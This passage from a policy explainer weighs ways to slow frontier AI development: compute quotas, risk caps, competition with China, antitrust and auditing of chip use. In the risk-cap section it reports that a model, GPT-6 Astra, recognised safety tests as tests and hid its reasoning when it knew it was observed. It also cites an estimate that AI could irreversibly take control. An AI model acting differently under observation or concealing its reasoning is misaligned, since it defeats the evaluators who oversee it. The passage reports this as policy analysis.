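Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). That may be true for Anthropic's competitive position, since it could lose customers to a rival in that time, even if the delay hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives.

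The benefits of the extra time may also outweigh the slowdown. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and is moving more than 100 others. Lifland's figure covers only the slowdown from the late run, and taking experienced people off capabilities research could slow the company more than that.

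Outsiders can't confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that only Anthropic knew the original date and will know when pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. The best evidence that the delay is real is Anthropic's disclosure of it in its October stock market filing, where a false statement could bring legal penalties.

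### Caps on assessed risk

All of these limits slow safe and dangerous work alike. The AI Futures Project's August paper therefore described a cap on risk as the ideal. Several outside groups would get the same access as a company's employees and estimate the chance that the company's work in a coming period would cause a catastrophe. The government would average the estimates and require each company to keep its average below, for example, 1% a month.

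The 1% comes from an illustration. The AI Futures Project supposes that a full-speed transition from automated programming to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control from people. It guesses that risk limits could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, and the risks are independent, the total is

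$1 - 0.99^{54} \approx 42\%$

This is an enormous risk for a government to accept. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. A monthly cap is also a flawed way to slow the transition, because more months mean more total risk. If the same transition took 30 months, three companies at the limit would reach a total risk of 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the government would have to lower the cap to just under 0.6% a month.

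A well-run risk cap would reward companies for choices that a limit on computing ignores. A company could earn permission to go faster by using a less efficient design that people can monitor, or by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved. Amodei favors a similar approach over caps on computing. Regulators would block the training or use of models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. Amodei's essay doesn't propose specific levels, as Diario TI points out.

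Nobody knows how to measure the risk. Westover argues that there is no convincing way, even in theory, to show that a model capable of great harm is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgment while companies pressed them to approve. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* reports that GPT-6 Astra recognized about half of its safety tests as tests, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released the model after the testers told the company that they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

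Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law without being honest. Westover also worries that a limit tied to dangerous models would take effect too late. Thieves could steal a company's methods before the company had built a model dangerous enough to trigger the limit.

Risk caps may become the best kind of limit once assessors have better methods. For now, limits on computing are cruder but harder to dispute. Lifland and Westover both take this view, and so put more weight on computing limits than the AI Futures Project's August paper did.

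### Competition with China

The most common objection to pacing is that China would take the lead. Amodei opposes a full pause partly for this reason. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump also rejected the September call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* described the same call as an attempt to hold China back.

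The stricter the limit, the more of its lead the United States would lose. American developers have about 16 times as much computing as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The fourfold cut in Larsen and Dean's example would leave them a little under four times as much, for a lead of about six months. The sevenfold cut under the August proposal would leave them just over twice as much, for a lead of about four months. Chinese developers would close the gap gradually, and only if they kept their own research at full speed.

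Chinese developers would also have less to copy if American developers slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that without American models and methods to learn from, China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice as far as it is now. It argues that Chinese developers could still catch up if the leaders slowed down, but would then progress more slowly without anyone ahead to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing or on AI-assisted research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

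The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, and notes that the government could lift the limits if China began catching up. It also argues that speed doesn't help much while security is poor, because China could steal American companies' models. That argument is strongest if companies use a slowdown to improve their security, as Anthropic says it is doing.

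A year is too short for people who think safety research needs many years. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate an agreement with China, and resume slowly only if the talks failed. The AI Futures Project's plan for such an agreement includes a joint pause of a couple of years. Semafor's *View* compares parts of the plan to a fairy tale, because the plan depends on leaders setting aside politics and self-interest.

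### Regulatory capture and antitrust

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules to serve itself, in this case by making it harder for new companies to compete. Sacks had responded to the September essay by pointing to product liability, which lets people sue a company for harm its products cause. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discusses whether product liability would be enough.

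Amodei replies that the law would cover only frontier companies, which should also remain liable for harm. Liability alone is a weak safeguard against the largest risks, because no company could pay for a global catastrophe. But the worry about regulatory capture is reasonable, especially for limits based on expert judgment. Westover, who wants much stricter limits than Amodei does, also expects companies to use safety assessments as a stamp of approval.

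A fixed share of computing leaves less room for favoritism, because an auditor can check a company's actual use against a set number. It would still favor some companies. Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it has, so it could fill a 70% quota for serving customers more easily than a company with many chips and few users. The company with the largest fleet would also still have the most computing for research.

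Companies could try to avoid regulation by agreeing on limits among themselves, since none of them wants to slow down alone. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's safety rules allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without similar safeguards. But American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts could treat an agreement to slow down as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection, so the firm considers government involvement important. A law that imposed the same limits on every company would avoid most of the problem, as do steps that a company takes alone, like Anthropic's.

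### Lost benefits and saved computing

A slowdown could delay medical and scientific advances. Amodei makes this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), the essay that called for a slowdown, and gives the example of his father, who died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

The loss depends on what the limit restricts. A minimum share for customers would give people more access to existing models, and Semafor argues that current AI could support years of growth if there were enough data centers. But some benefits may need models that don't exist yet, and more chips for today's models won't provide those benefits.

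The Institute for Progress would therefore set limits that take effect only if automated AI research passes a dangerous threshold. Companies would then have to move computing power and staff from the riskiest research to safety work or to new uses of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, recommend preparing for this now but aren't sure that pacing would do more good than harm. A conditional limit avoids restricting companies over a danger that may never arise. But it depends on someone noticing in time that the threshold has been passed, and the earliest median forecast for fully automated programming among AI Futures Project members is 2027.

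A slowdown could be dangerous when it ends, because chip makers would have kept selling chips and companies could move them all to research. The AI Futures Project calls this saved computing "dry tinder". If Anthropic spent two years using 5% of its computing for research and then returned to 66%, its research computing would immediately rise about 13-fold. If its fleet had also quadrupled each year during those two years, it would have 16 times as much research computing as before the limits began. Much of the postponed progress could then follow within months.

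Ending the limits gradually would reduce the jump, if governments could enforce a gradual end. Limiting the supply of chips would help more, but it would also leave less computing for customers. For an international agreement, the AI Futures Project has suggested "mutually assured compute destruction", in which either side could destroy the other's chips if the agreement collapsed. It considers the problem less serious for limits within one country, because those would probably last only about a year.

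### What outsiders can check

Computing is one of the easier parts of AI development to verify. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists several reasons, including that computing is measurable and that only a few companies have enough for frontier work. How much outsiders can see depends on whether they look for buildings, chips or the work the chips do.

Satellite images and permits show large buildings and roughly how much power they use. Epoch AI's site data covered about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026, and its more recent estimate is 46%. A government with its own satellites and the authority to demand electricity records could cover far more.

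Large runs need large sites, or several connected ones. If each H100 and its share of the equipment draws about 1.5 kilowatts, a three-month run of GPT-6 Astra's estimated size would need about 375 megawatts, or less with newer chips. That is as much as a whole building at Fairwater Wisconsin. A run of 1e26 FLOP would need only 24 megawatts, so its site would be easy to miss among ordinary data centers. Monitoring buildings could therefore help check an agreement that limits only the largest runs, but not one with a low cap.

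Sales records cover chips that satellites miss. Most advanced chips come from a few manufacturers, which know their direct customers. The records get less reliable as chips change hands, and smuggled chips may disappear from them. They show who owns a chip rather than who uses it. For example, SpaceX bought the chips in Colossus 1, but Anthropic rents them. In mid-2026, Epoch AI listed no user for a site in Nusajaya, Malaysia. The site had about 280,000 H100-equivalents, more than a run of Astra's size would need.

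Neither buildings nor sales records show what the chips are used for. A site that trains a new model can look the same from outside as one that serves customers, and a company can switch between the two uses without changing the building.

### Checking how chips are used

Larsen and Dean propose that companies keep a log of every job on their chips. Each entry would give the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the user and the kind of work. Each company would convert the chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI tools and staff would then sort the jobs into those that make models more capable and those that don't. The company would publish the totals, including idle chips, and an independent auditor would check them against the records.

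Sorting the work is the weakest step. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety, but they admit that many cases are borderline. Much of the work also looks alike at the hardware level, because reinforcement learning and serving customers both rely on inference. An auditor therefore has to follow the data and talk to staff to find out where the model's outputs go.

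Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to take in outside evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz says the companies haven't given evaluators full employee-like access because they want to protect trade secrets. Evaluators with partial access can still catch careless violations, but a company determined to cheat could hide the important jobs from them. The AI Futures Project thinks harsh penalties and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to enforce rules within the United States, though it would prefer auditors inside the companies too.

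Countries that distrust each other will want evidence that doesn't depend on a company's staff. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, amodo gives the example of a system that could prove certain chips run only inference and never training. One approach is to record the traffic between chips with devices attached to the network. Training requires chips to exchange corrections at every step, while separate copies of a model can serve users with much less communication. Secure hardware could also certify which program ran on a chip. The AI Futures Project says that international agreements would need more robust hardware than exists now, because a government could tamper with equipment in ways that a company probably wouldn't.

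How accurate auditors need to be depends on the limit. Suppose OpenAI had hidden 1% of its fleet at the end of 2025, or about 17,000 H100-equivalents. If research had been capped at 15% of the fleet, OpenAI would have used 16%, which would hardly matter. But the hidden chips could have done a run of about 1e26 FLOP in three months, so a ban on runs of that size would have failed.

An international agreement has less room for error, because it would have to last for years and cover undeclared chips, which the AI Futures Project calls "dark compute". Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If an agreement missed 1% of these and one government gathered the missing chips, that government could do a training run of GPT-6 Astra's estimated size in under four months. Tracking chips from the day they are made is much easier than finding them later, so the AI Futures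 Project wants governments to start tracking them before any agreement exists.
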